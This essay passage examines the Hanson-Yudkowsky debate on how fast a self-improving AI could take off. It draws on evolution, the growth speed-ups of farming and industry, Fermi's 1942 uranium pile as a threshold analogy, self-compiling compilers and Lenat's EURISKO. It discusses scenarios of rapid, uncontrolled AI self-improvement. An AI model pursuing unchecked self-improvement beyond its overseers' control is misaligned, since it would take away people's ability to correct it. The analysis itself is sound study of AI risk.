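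AI developers, by contrast, always try to make their systems useful. If an easy change would make those systems far more useful, somebody will probably make it early, and the gains should arrive gradually. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compared evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the company finally hires salespeople, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. A company that cared about sales from the start would never have such a jump.

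Yudkowsky responded at length in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for it. He also said that systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3, were already more general than an animal at a similar stage, though in a shallow way. But he thought Christiano had given reasons why the past might not apply and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress without defending that assumption.

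Yudkowsky argued that although natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, some fairly small addition to an ape's brain produced a mind that could go from chipping hand axes to building nuclear reactors. He concluded that the space of possible designs must contain at least one place where a small change brings abilities across a very wide range of subjects. Such a place can exist whether or not selection was directed toward it, and AI developers might come across another. He added that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of their effect on the environment.

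Yudkowsky has good evidence that such a place exists, which weakens any claim that a technology's effects must grow in step with its design. Christiano's point is about the order in which developers will find things. If they are rewarded for every increase in usefulness, they may find many less general but profitable systems first, even if a sudden gain in generality comes later. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had described such an intermediate system in any detail, or explained why a fully general one would not overtake it within a few years. That was a fair objection, but the lack of a description in 2021 was weak evidence that the systems would not appear.

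The comparison also leaves out the intermediate steps. Alexander noted that *Homo erectus* probably had language and spread over most of the Old World, but had neither mathematics nor the dominance of modern humans. Seven million years is still short on an evolutionary scale. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when complex animals became common, are scaled to the history of AI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, seven million years corresponds to only about one year. Alexander called this scaling very forced. He was persuaded that the chimpanzee analogy should not carry much weight, and remarked that Yudkowsky kept using it after promising to reason from causes instead.

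Ngo was less ready to accept Christiano's reply. He considered three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture, and gave rough odds that each was the most important: culture may not be useful until a species is clever enough (40%), it may be useful but hard for selection to favour (45%), or it may be too complex for other animals to evolve (15%). Only the second fits Christiano's account well. If culture becomes useful suddenly, even a process that optimised for it throughout might show a jump.

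Ngo also doubted that developers would always notice simple, powerful changes. For example, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Modern developers shape systems indirectly, through training, so they may not be able to ask for the ability they want, and may have to train on easily measured tasks and hope that the results generalise. One commenter replied that even clumsy developers, unlike evolution, reward usefulness, and that progress in usefulness should be gradual as long as they keep doing so.

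Ngo suggested a thought experiment to separate the two views, in which someone breeds monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect the monkeys to advance much more evenly than human ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt as that of human ancestors, and said that the whole question had moved him only a little towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

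## Farming, writing and industry

Human evolution is a single case, so Hanson checked Yudkowsky's ideas against a longer record in his June 2008 post on meta-level determinism, which the two reprinted in their book. As he read Yudkowsky, the largest speed-ups should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson noted that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for this ranking, so its support had to come from history.

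### Five events in the fossil record

Hanson began with the main dramatic events in the fossil record. The table gives his dates and the opinion of each event that Yudkowsky gave in a reply that November.

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened a rich new range of designs; arguably a meta-level change |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (thread-like microbes without a cell nucleus) | 3.5 | Unimportant |
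| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexually reproducing eukaryotes | 1.1 | The model case of a meta-level change |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 | Opened a huge new range of designs without changing how evolution works |

Most of these events were not meta-level changes, and Hanson added that the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in the record than any of them. But the largest event on Yudkowsky's list, the start of natural selection, could hardly have appeared in the record, because it happened before there were cells to leave fossils.

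The dates may also reflect luck more than the speed of evolution. As in the lockpicker example, steps that needed great luck should be spread evenly through the available time, and Hanson argues in *Life Without Hard Steps* that the great steps of evolution roughly fit this pattern. If he's right, the dates are poor evidence about whether sex or cells made evolution faster.

Yudkowsky replied that meta-level changes are rare because natural selection has no foresight, so most of the record must have other causes. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later will die out unless it also helps its bearers within a generation or two. Biologists therefore can't explain the origin of sex by saying that it makes evolution faster.

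### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky returned to his three quantities to explain the record without ranking innovations by level. They were resources, efficiency and slope, his term for the supply of good designs within easy reach. In evolution, the number of animals in a population is one of the resources.

He gave a rough example of how additional resources can help much less than their quantity suggests. He guessed that when a population is too small for every possible mutation to occur in each generation, the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of the population. On that guess, an increase from ten thousand animals to a million would make evolution only one and a half times as fast.

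Slope explained most of the progress in his account of life. Cells allowed chemicals to specialise and retain what they produced. Many-celled animals introduced specialised cells with identical genes. He also pointed out that progress can accelerate exponentially without any meta-level change, if each piece of knowledge makes others easier to find. A large speed-up from an object-level innovation would therefore not contradict him.

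It is hard to think of a history that would count against Yudkowsky's argument, because nobody can measure the slope of the space of designs separately from the progress it is supposed to explain. Yudkowsky admitted that his theories had many adjustable parts, and when he reached DNA he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down. Hanson agreed that the effect of an innovation depends on much more than whether it is meta-level. He thought the amount of new search space it opens up was another useful measure.

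### The first replicator

Yudkowsky would compare a self-improving AI with only one past event, the origin of life. He wrote that for about nine billion years after the Big Bang, nothing in the universe built on its earlier successes. For example, a star that burned longer did not pass that trait on to other stars. Then a molecule, or perhaps a circle of chemicals that each helped to make the next, began to copy itself.

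He supposed that such a pattern had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of forming by accident. Ten billion copies would raise the probability of coming across it to only 10⁻²⁰. The copying errors mattered far more, because some of them made better replicators. These became common and varied in turn, so the search could continue from its best results.

Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to separate this search from the material that carried it out. Replacing the first few tons of replicators with a few dozen modern cells would move evolution ahead by billions of years, although it would look like a setback to someone who measured only the mass of living matter. The new cells would soon multiply to replace the lost mass.

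Hanson accepted almost all of this history, adding only that life had probably begun before the Earth existed, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to use it. Yudkowsky compared only the size of the two events, without extrapolating from one to the other. The origin of life is good evidence that a new kind of process can matter more than everything before it, and that past trends may give no warning of it, but it is poor evidence for a fast takeoff, because on Hanson's dates evolution took more than three billion years to get from cells to animals. The replicator also had no competing search process, whereas a self-improving AI would start in a world full of engineers and probably other AIs.

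### Growth before and after farming

Hanson put more weight on the economic record. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he estimated that the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during about two million years of hunting and gathering. That is a little under nine doublings, or about one every 250,000 years. After farming began, about 10,000 years ago, the farming population doubled every 900 years. World output now doubles about every 15 years. By these figures, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. He extrapolated from these figures to forecast the next speed-up.

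Hanson thought that the arrival of humans had brought a speed-up of similar size, whereas Yudkowsky's theory, as he read it, required a much larger one. This comparison is weak because he measured growth before humans by the size of animal brains and growth after they arrived by population. He called his estimates for these early periods very speculative. Farming is a better test. It looks like an object-level innovation, yet on Hanson's figures it brought a larger speed-up than industry did.

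The farming figure is uncertain too. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself*, an earlier summary of his data, Hanson put both of the last two speed-ups at more than a hundredfold. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, found that archaeological data are too coarse to show how hunter-gatherer populations changed. Growth rates estimated from such data are many times lower than those of hunter-gatherers in recent history. A doubling time of 250,000 years is therefore an average over a very long period that may hide many booms and collapses.

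Farming did increase population, though not steadily. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* used the proportion of young people among buried skeletons as a sign of population growth, and found that farming led to about 720 years of growth in Europe, followed by nearly a thousand years of relative stability. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later. Hanson's steady doubling across the whole farming era probably reflects, in part, the spread of farming from one region to another.

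### Did writing matter?

Hanson accepted that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but he found it implausible that writing was the cause, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farmers. He thought farming came from people gradually learning more about plants and animals. Eventually they knew enough to live off the plants near one place, so they no longer had to keep moving.

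Yudkowsky said he hadn't been thinking of farming when he listed major innovations. When he did, he put it before writing, as Hanson had. In his account, people learned that seeds grow into plants and told their friends and children. Well-fed hunter-gatherers gave way to a hundred times as many poorly fed farmers. Once the farmers grew a surplus, tax collectors took it, which supported governments, cities and specialised professions. People in the cities then invented writing. He later added that farmers could trade regularly, which created debts and a need to record them.

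Archaeology supports this order. The earliest known writing, mostly administrative records, comes from Mesopotamia a little before 3000 BC, when people there had been farming for thousands of years. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so a warmer and more stable climate probably mattered as well as the accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasised.

The two men still disagreed about why farming was important. Hanson cared about the jump in growth rates. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing and telephones. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally. Hanson agreed that writing was part of the sequence of changes, but thought specialisation was a more promising main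 cause. He still found it hard to see how specialisation could have produced the speed-up.

Besides the hungrier wolf, Yudkowsky had other reasons for distrusting population and output as measures of progress. Many human inventions were better weapons, which might reduce the population if they affected it at all. Even in business, a cheaper way of making something may bring its inventor little profit, because competition passes the savings to customers. He thought material growth comes only at the end of a long chain of causes.

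A reader of Overcoming Bias was puzzled that Hanson's growth curve flattens around 500 to 300 BC, centuries famous for advances in knowledge. Another commenter answered that this fame is rather Eurocentric, while the population estimates are not. Still, the mismatch suggests that knowledge and output can change independently for centuries. That weakens Hanson's test and means that a great advance in thinking may take a long time to affect the world.

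### What changed with industry

Hanson guessed that the important change behind the Industrial Revolution was the formation of networks of "science-like specialists", which became possible only when the economy reached a certain size and density. He did not think scientific thinking alone had started it. Such thinking had appeared in many times and places, he wrote, and had not been very useful by itself.

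The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 economics prize, has studied the same problem for decades. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), written for general readers, describes his distinction between two kinds of useful knowledge. Propositional knowledge explains why something works, and prescriptive knowledge is the instructions for making it work. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly had only prescriptive knowledge, so they could not easily build on what they knew and wasted effort on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines.

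During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurement and repeatable experiments, and scientific and practical knowledge began to improve each other. For example, research on atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine. Once steelmakers understood how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron, they could make better steel. Mokyr also thinks that Britain needed skilled artisans who could turn designs into products, and institutions that stopped groups threatened by change from blocking it.

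This account supports Hanson's view of science. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), reporting on Mokyr's work, noted that many earlier societies had scientific breakthroughs. Between 1300 and 1700, heavy ploughs, windmills, the printing press and Newton's laws had no noticeable effect on long-run income per person in England or Sweden. Over the past two centuries, income per person in both countries has grown by about 1.5% a year. Printing and Newtonian physics surely improved how people think and share ideas, so such improvements do not always raise growth quickly.

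Income per person is an imperfect measure for the period before industry, however, because extra food then tended to produce more people instead of richer ones. This is much the same problem as with the wolves. Hanson's figures for total population and output avoid some of this difficulty but are much less precise.

Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, studied something close to Hanson's networks of specialists. In the mid-eighteenth century, most British patents for machines went to manufacturers who invented for their own trades. Engineers received almost no patents before 1760, but their share rose to about 10% in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20% by the 1840s and just under 30% in the 1860s.

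Engineers produced more patents per decade than any other group of inventors, and their patents were of higher quality on several measures. They also worked more often with co-inventors and on a wider range of technologies. Hanlon followed individuals over time and found that they became more productive once they began to call themselves engineers, which suggests that the pattern is not just the result of the best inventors adopting the title. French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise in the number of engineers, and many of the engineers active in France were British.

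In an essay on the same work, Hanlon explains how this could have changed the growth rate. In standard growth models, the method of producing new technology is fixed, so an economy approaches a constant growth rate. In his model, some people begin to specialise in invention and become better at it, which can move the economy onto a faster path. He treats this as one mechanism among several. The model shows that it could work, but doesn't measure how much of the actual speed-up came from engineers.

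Other studies support Hanson's emphasis on connections between inventors. *The Diffusion of Knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution* (Galofré-Vilà, 2023) found more innovation in British counties with more libraries, booksellers, friendly societies and Masonic lodges. *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution* (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2024) estimated that British inventors faced lower barriers to knowledge than French ones, enough to make a meaningful difference to growth. *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) attributes part of Britain's lead to craftsmen who could adapt and improve other people's inventions. But economists have not yet fully explained growth driven by innovation, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025).

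Hanson was right that writing did not cause the speed-up that came with farming, though Yudkowsky never really claimed that it did. The rise of industry supports Yudkowsky's argument more than Hanson allowed. Networks of specialists changed how people produced inventions, so they were a meta-level change on any natural definition of the term. Hanson correctly guessed that these networks were what changed, but that counts against his claim that meta-level changes and speed-ups have little connection.

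### Hanson's dilemma

Hanson asked why a future meta-level change should bring a speed-up if past ones had not clearly done so. Yudkowsky could reply that past changes had visibly sped up history, but he would need evidence, and he had rejected the most obvious measures. Otherwise he had little historical support and had to rely on his reasoning about recursion.

Yudkowsky mostly took the second course. He argued that past progress had come with hardly any recursion, so "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion". Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he must surely have some other data. Yudkowsky answered that more precise predictions need more evidence. Forecasting a doubling time requires a close fit to data, he said, but he was only asking whether the curves would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. But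 judging how narrow that range is also requires some knowledge of the curves.

A commenter under *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion of Hanson's post, suggested that deeper changes take longer to have a visible effect. Suppose that one invention permanently adds 1 unit of output, while a better method of inventing adds another 0.05 units each year. The method matches the invention after 20 years. If a still deeper change makes the yearly gain itself grow by 0.001 units a year, its total gain after *t* years is 0.0005*t*². That gain takes about 45 years to reach 1 unit and 100 years to match the better method.

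This delay is a good reason not to expect growth to speed up suddenly when someone invents writing. It also makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test, because a long enough delay can explain almost any missing speed-up. If a self-improving AI faced the same delay, its early gains would look unimpressive, although a machine that thinks much faster than people might get through it quickly.

The Industrial Revolution is a better answer to Hanson's question than the one Yudkowsky gave in 2008, because a change in the method of invention probably helped cause a large and lasting speed-up. But that change took about a century and involved thousands of people, and other countries eventually adopted it. The example supports Yudkowsky's view that the process that produces improvements is important, and Hanson's view that the gains are likely to spread widely.

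Yudkowsky would reply that engineers could not redesign their own brains, so each improvement in method had to wait for people to find it. Writing, printing, experimental science and professional engineering did follow one another at shorter and shorter intervals, as one would expect if better methods help people find better methods. Hanson would expect the same pattern, because a larger and denser economy has more people who might find better methods.

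## Fermi's uranium pile and the threshold for a self-sustaining process

The second of Yudkowsky's five reasons to expect sudden jumps was cycles, in which the same change repeats. Farming and industry, by contrast, grew out of one change leading to a different one. His example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started on 2 December 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

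A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, a process called fission. The atom then releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape from the reactor or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

### The experiment of 2 December 1942

Fermi's team stacked graphite bricks in layers, with lumps of uranium in every other layer, and called the structure a pile. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium atoms. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so *k* rose with each layer. The team stopped at 57 layers. By then the pile held about 350 tonnes of graphite and 42 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide, according to the Nuclear Museum. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held the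 reaction back, and any one strip could keep *k* below 1.

*The First Pile* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1946) reconstructs the day largely from the memories of people who were there. In the morning the physicist George Weil began to pull out the last control rod a little at a time. After each step the neutron counters sped up and then settled at the rate Fermi had predicted. Shortly before lunch a safety rod dropped into the pile because its trigger point was set too low. At 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the control rod out another foot, and Fermi said that this time the count would keep climbing. It climbed until 3:53, when he ordered the emergency rod back in.

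Yudkowsky told the story in much the same way in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He gave *k* as 1.0006 and wrote that the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes while the pile ran for 28 minutes. That value of *k* does not quite fit a two-minute doubling time. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) gave 1.0006 as the approximate value with all the cadmium removed, and reported that the intensity then doubled about once a minute. On 2 December the control rod was probably still partly inside the pile. According to *Simulation of the CP-1 model* (2023), a study from France's atomic energy agency (CEA), *k* reached 1 with about 8.5 feet of that rod still inserted.

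Doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes would have multiplied the intensity by about 16,000. The run ended at about half a watt, according to the official US account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, so it would have had to start at about 0.03 milliwatts. But Fermi's formula for converting neutron counts into power gives about 3 milliwatts for the unfinished pile at layer 54, which is only seven or eight doublings below half a watt. The growth was therefore slower than Yudkowsky's figures imply, at least for part of the run. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives a time of only 4.5 minutes at about half a watt, which may cover only the end of the run.

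### Just below the threshold and just above it

If each event triggers *k* others on average, one event leads to an average of *k* events in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …. When *k* is below 1, each term is smaller than the last and the total is 1/(1 − *k*). A *k* of 0.5 gives 2 events, 0.9 gives 10, and 0.9994 gives about 1,667. When *k* is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink and the average total has no limit.

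A few uranium atoms are always splitting on their own, so new chains were constantly starting in the pile. Below the threshold, each chain died out and the intensity settled at a level proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), which is why the counters kept levelling off that morning.

The pile is a good example of a gradual change with an abrupt effect. Yudkowsky compared a *k* of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. They differ by only about 0.12%, but after 10,000 generations a single starting neutron has on average 0.0025 living descendants in the first case and about 400 in the second. He pointed out that it would have been a dangerous mistake to expect 57 layers to behave much like 56.

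However, there were warning signs before the pile reached the threshold. The intensity rose about 300-fold between layers 15 and 54, while the pile was still below the threshold, because 1/(1 − *k*) rises steeply as *k* approaches 1. Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre and measured its radioactivity in the morning. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading to get a number that falls to zero when *k* reaches 1.

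| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi placed the threshold. A line through the readings at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53, so even a forecast made ten layers early would have been nearly right and would have erred on the safe side. The pile's intensity was already rising below the threshold, unlike the curve Yudkowsky imagined for AI, and anyone who measured the right quantity could have predicted the change.

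### Why the doubling took minutes

The speed of a chain reaction depends on both *k* and the time between generations. If that time averages *τ* seconds and *k* is slightly above 1, the number of neutrons doubles in about 0.69*τ*/(*k* − 1) seconds.

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission appear almost at once. In a typical slow-neutron reactor, these prompt neutrons cause the next fission after about a thousandth of a second. About 0.65% of neutrons come later, from the decay of the fragments, and take about 13 seconds on average. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations from 0.001 seconds to about 0.085 seconds. With *k* at 1.0006, the doubling time is about 98 seconds, close to what Fermi measured. If all the neutrons were prompt, the doubling time would be just over one second.

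Delayed neutrons no longer slow the reaction's growth when *k* rises above about 1.0065, because prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction without them. The Chicago pile's *k* had risen less than a tenth of the way from 1 to this value. Kimpland, Grove and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assemblies*, describe a 1945 experiment that exceeded it. The physicist Otto Frisch's group at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, dropped a slug of uranium hydride through a hole in a larger mass of the same material. For about a hundredth of a second, the assembly could sustain a reaction on prompt neutrons alone. It produced bursts of more than 10¹⁵ neutrons within three thousandths of a second.

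Yudkowsky joked that if Fermi had ignored the threshold, it would have been a bad year to be a student at the University of Chicago. One layer too many would have been dangerous only if nobody had pushed a cadmium rod back in for a long time. More layers would have left much less time to do this. If each extra layer added about 0.0006 to *k*, as the last one did, ten or eleven more with no cadmium in the pile would have brought it to the point where delayed neutrons no longer slowed the reaction's growth.

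The same distinction applies to AI. Even if each improvement led to more than one further improvement, progress could be slow if each round had to wait for a long training run or a new generation of chips, which would act like delayed neutrons. An ordinary growing economy can be above its threshold and still take years to double. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suspected that this was the real disagreement, with Hanson thinking there would be time to push in the control rods and Yudkowsky thinking the builders were close to assembling a bomb.

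The pile also weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a moderate takeoff is unlikely because it requires the curves to fall within a narrow range. Operators keep a reactor's *k* within a very narrow range by measuring the reaction and adjusting it. Fermi needed to move a rod only a centimetre or two now and then to keep the intensity constant. A narrow range is much easier to hit on purpose than by accident if the builders have something like a control rod and growth is slow enough for them to use it.

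### A compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky's second example was a computer program whose *k* is far below 1. An optimising compiler translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what would happen if someone wrote such a compiler in its own language and ran it on itself. The compiler would become faster, and one might expect a second pass to make it faster again.

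An ordinary compiler gains speed only once from compiling itself. It must preserve what a program computes and can change only how quickly the program computes it. The faster version therefore applies the same optimisations as the slower one, so compiling its own source code again produces an identical result.

Yudkowsky then noticed an exception for a compiler that has so many possible optimisations to search through that it always runs out of time and uses whatever it has found by then. A faster version gets further in the same time. If the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the benefit of searching is proportional to the amount of searching done, the second pass finds 20% more optimisations, raising the total speedup to 24%. The next pass raises it to 24.8%, and further passes approach 25% without exceeding it.

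This is the same sum as for the pile, with *k* equal to 0.2. The compiler's speed, as a multiple of its original speed, approaches 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportionality unrealistic. A real compiler would probably gain less, since a sensible search often tries the best optimisations first.

The size of a program's first gain in speed is a poor guide to its later growth. Suppose one program's first improvement makes it three times as fast, but each later improvement adds a fifth as much speed as the one before. It will never exceed 3.5 times its starting speed. Another program might first gain only 0.1% of its starting speed, with each later gain 10% larger than the last. After 100 rounds it would be more than 100 times as fast.

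### Why improvements are not like fissions

Yudkowsky conceded that a self-improving AI would not behave as regularly as a uranium pile. A programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, and has to invent a new one each time. He said the same of insight, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. He still thought that if improvements triggered one another regularly enough, one could ask what the average *k* was.

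An average such as *k* is useful for forecasting only if it stays roughly constant. It stayed nearly constant in the pile because each fission used up a tiny part of the uranium, so the next neutron met almost the same material. When an AI improves itself, however, it changes the system that produces the next improvement. The change may leave fewer easy improvements to find, which lowers *k*, or make the system better at finding them, which raises it.

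A falling *k* can stop a process that starts well above the threshold. If *k* starts at 1.5 and falls by 5% with each generation, the number of improvements per generation rises from one to about six, then declines, and the process dies out after a total of about 66 improvements. If *k* stayed at 1.5, the twenty-fifth generation alone would contain about 25,000. The two cases would be hard to tell apart from the first few generations.

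Chain reactions can also weaken themselves. Kimpland and colleagues reprint a talk in which Frisch described the death of Harry Daghlian, who had worked on the 1945 experiment. Daghlian was stacking blocks around a mass of nuclear material when one slipped and the reaction ran away. Frisch thought the heat had probably made the material expand, which shut the reaction off, but the radiation had already been enough to kill him. So a process that limits itself can still do great harm before it stops, and the possibility that an AI's improvements will eventually run out is little comfort unless they run out early.

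### Fermi had a model

Fermi could predict which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that nobody could make a comparable prediction for AI. One of them, Tyrrell, thought the story might favour Hanson, who was using established theory to predict that a local foom was very unlikely. Yudkowsky's replies reminded Tyrrell of someone warning Fermi that an unforeseen event between layers 32 and 33 might upset his calculations. Tyrrell thought such a critic should show where the calculations were wrong.

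Another commenter, Chris Hibbert, thought this gave Hanson too much credit. Fermi had described an exact mechanism and tested its predictions, whereas Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. But Hibbert added that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical or physical model either, so the story showed only that a sudden takeoff was plausible. Hanson agreed that theories of economic growth were nowhere near as precise as nuclear physics. He claimed only that they were at least as well thought out and as well tested against reality as Yudkowsky's theories. Hibbert granted this.

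Yudkowsky wrote in the post that economists measure repeatable production but rarely ask how many discoveries it takes to produce another. Commenters referred him to endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which new ideas come from within the economy. He withdrew the remark and went to read about the theory.

The objection is right about 2008, but Fermi's success depended less on theory than the commenters supposed. His team built about thirty smaller test piles, and the values of *k* he calculated from such tests were too low by about 0.003 or 0.004, several times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold. His precise forecast came from nightly readings of the pile itself as it grew. The team had planned a considerably taller pile and stopped early only because those readings showed the threshold approaching.

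A comparable forecast for AI would require measuring how much further improvement each improvement triggers in systems still below the threshold. Economists estimate a rough counterpart of *k*, the returns exponent *r*, from the history of research. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a figure for AI in 2008.

### Hanson's warning about hockey sticks

On 4 December 2008 Hanson answered Yudkowsky's claim that progress would be either flat or explosive with a post called "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". Internet start-ups of the 1990s were notorious for sales forecasts that stayed low for a while and then shot upwards, in the shape of a hockey stick. Hanson imagined a company that examines many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. The company would lose most of a million dollars in the slow cases and make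 billions in the fast ones, so it calls itself an excellent investment even if the chance of a fast case is only 0.1%.

A 0.1% chance of $5 billion is worth $5 million on average, but the large share of fast cases among the models doesn't justify even that probability. Very few million-dollar investments return billions. Hanson added that nations and species also have complicated dynamics, yet few of them grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. The universe looks empty, which suggested to him that explosive growth is rare there too.

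Yudkowsky replied that he too expected the vast majority of AIs to fail, but that companies such as Microsoft and Google had created enormous demand, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevented such success. He attributed many of the limits on human economies to poor incentives, regulation, taxes and the difficulty of running large organisations, and thought that a single mind would not face these problems. He also argued that an AI doing its own research would change the shape of the growth curve, as when the owner of a bond starts reinvesting the payments. A $100 bond that pays 5% a year yields $500 over a century if the owner spends the payments, but the $100 becomes about $13,000 if the owner reinvests them at the same rate.

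Hanson replied that he had never said that nothing explodes, only that being able to think of models with an explosion is little evidence about whether one will happen. He also argued that returns can diminish even without taxes or bad management, because people take the easiest gains first. This would apply to a single mind too, and it is the same effect that makes *k* fall.

Hanson had the stronger argument about probabilities. Many companies reinvest their profits, and most of them do not grow a thousandfold, so a feedback loop alone is weak evidence of an explosion. Yudkowsky was right that a low success rate does not rule out a takeoff, because if thousands of people try to build a self-improving AI, only one has to succeed. But that argument works only if each attempt has a non-negligible chance of success, and the example of Fermi's pile gives no reason to think it does.

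Hanson and Yudkowsky ended by disagreeing about what counts as recursion. Hanson used the word for any case in which one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, and said standard growth theory has many such cases. Yudkowsky wanted to keep it for a new loop that connects the final product of a process to the design of something near its start, as when minds begin to make minds. Hanson replied that better transport also does this, because it lets people trade over larger distances and specialise more, and some of those specialists then improve transport.

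## EURISKO: why a program that rewrote its own rules stopped improving

A compiler cannot change the process that produces its improvements. In 2008 Yudkowsky knew of one program that partly could, EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed between 1976 and the early 1980s. Its rules could modify its other rules, including the rules for making new ones. In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that it was more recursive than either humans or natural selection. Its war fleets beat human players in a national tournament. But each improvement led to too few others, and the program stopped getting better.

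Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about why EURISKO stalled. The cause matters because it determines what a later program would need to keep improving.

### Rules that worked on rules

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM started with some concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. One heuristic made a new concept from the overlap when some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who partly rebuilt both programs, explained how this led to prime numbers. Some factorisations of numbers are pairs, so AM made these a separate category and then looked at which numbers had them. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, counted this among AM's most exciting discoveries.

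AM then slowed down. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, it apparently could not produce powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat tried to fix this by making heuristics another subject for the program to study.

Lenat described the program in a long 1983 paper, *EURISKO*. The program stored each concept as a unit, which *Eurisko, The Computer With a Mind of Its Own*, an Alicia Patterson Foundation article that Yudkowsky cited, compares to a box of labelled slots. The unit for an energy gun, for instance, had slots for its weapon type, its damage and a score for its usefulness. A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for its conditions, actions and past performance. So any heuristic that could examine and alter concepts could also examine and alter heuristics.

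One of EURISKO's heuristics recommended generalising anything that had often worked. Following it, the program took a successful rule called H12 and replaced an AND in its conditions with an OR. The new rule appeared relevant much more often than H12, but it never was. The program deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Most were too sweeping, so the program gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it did. One surviving rule prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

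Such improvements took a lot of computation. The program could test an idea about a warship by simulating some battles. To test a rule for producing such ideas, it might have to produce and test a dozen of them, and Lenat estimated that this took about ten times as much effort. By the same arithmetic, testing a rule for producing rules would require a dozen new rules with a dozen ideas each, or 144 tests. Feedback therefore got slower with each added level of rules.

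### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in a science-fiction game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and the design of the two fleets mostly decides the battle. A ship has about 50 adjustable features with about ten possible values each, which makes around 10⁵⁰ possible designs, far too many to check one by one.

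Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the design, simulated a battle between the old fleet and the new one, and tried to extract a general rule from the result. It made changes at random at first, then began to use the rules it had extracted to guide them. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes, so it could have run at most about 39,000 in 1,300 hours of computing.

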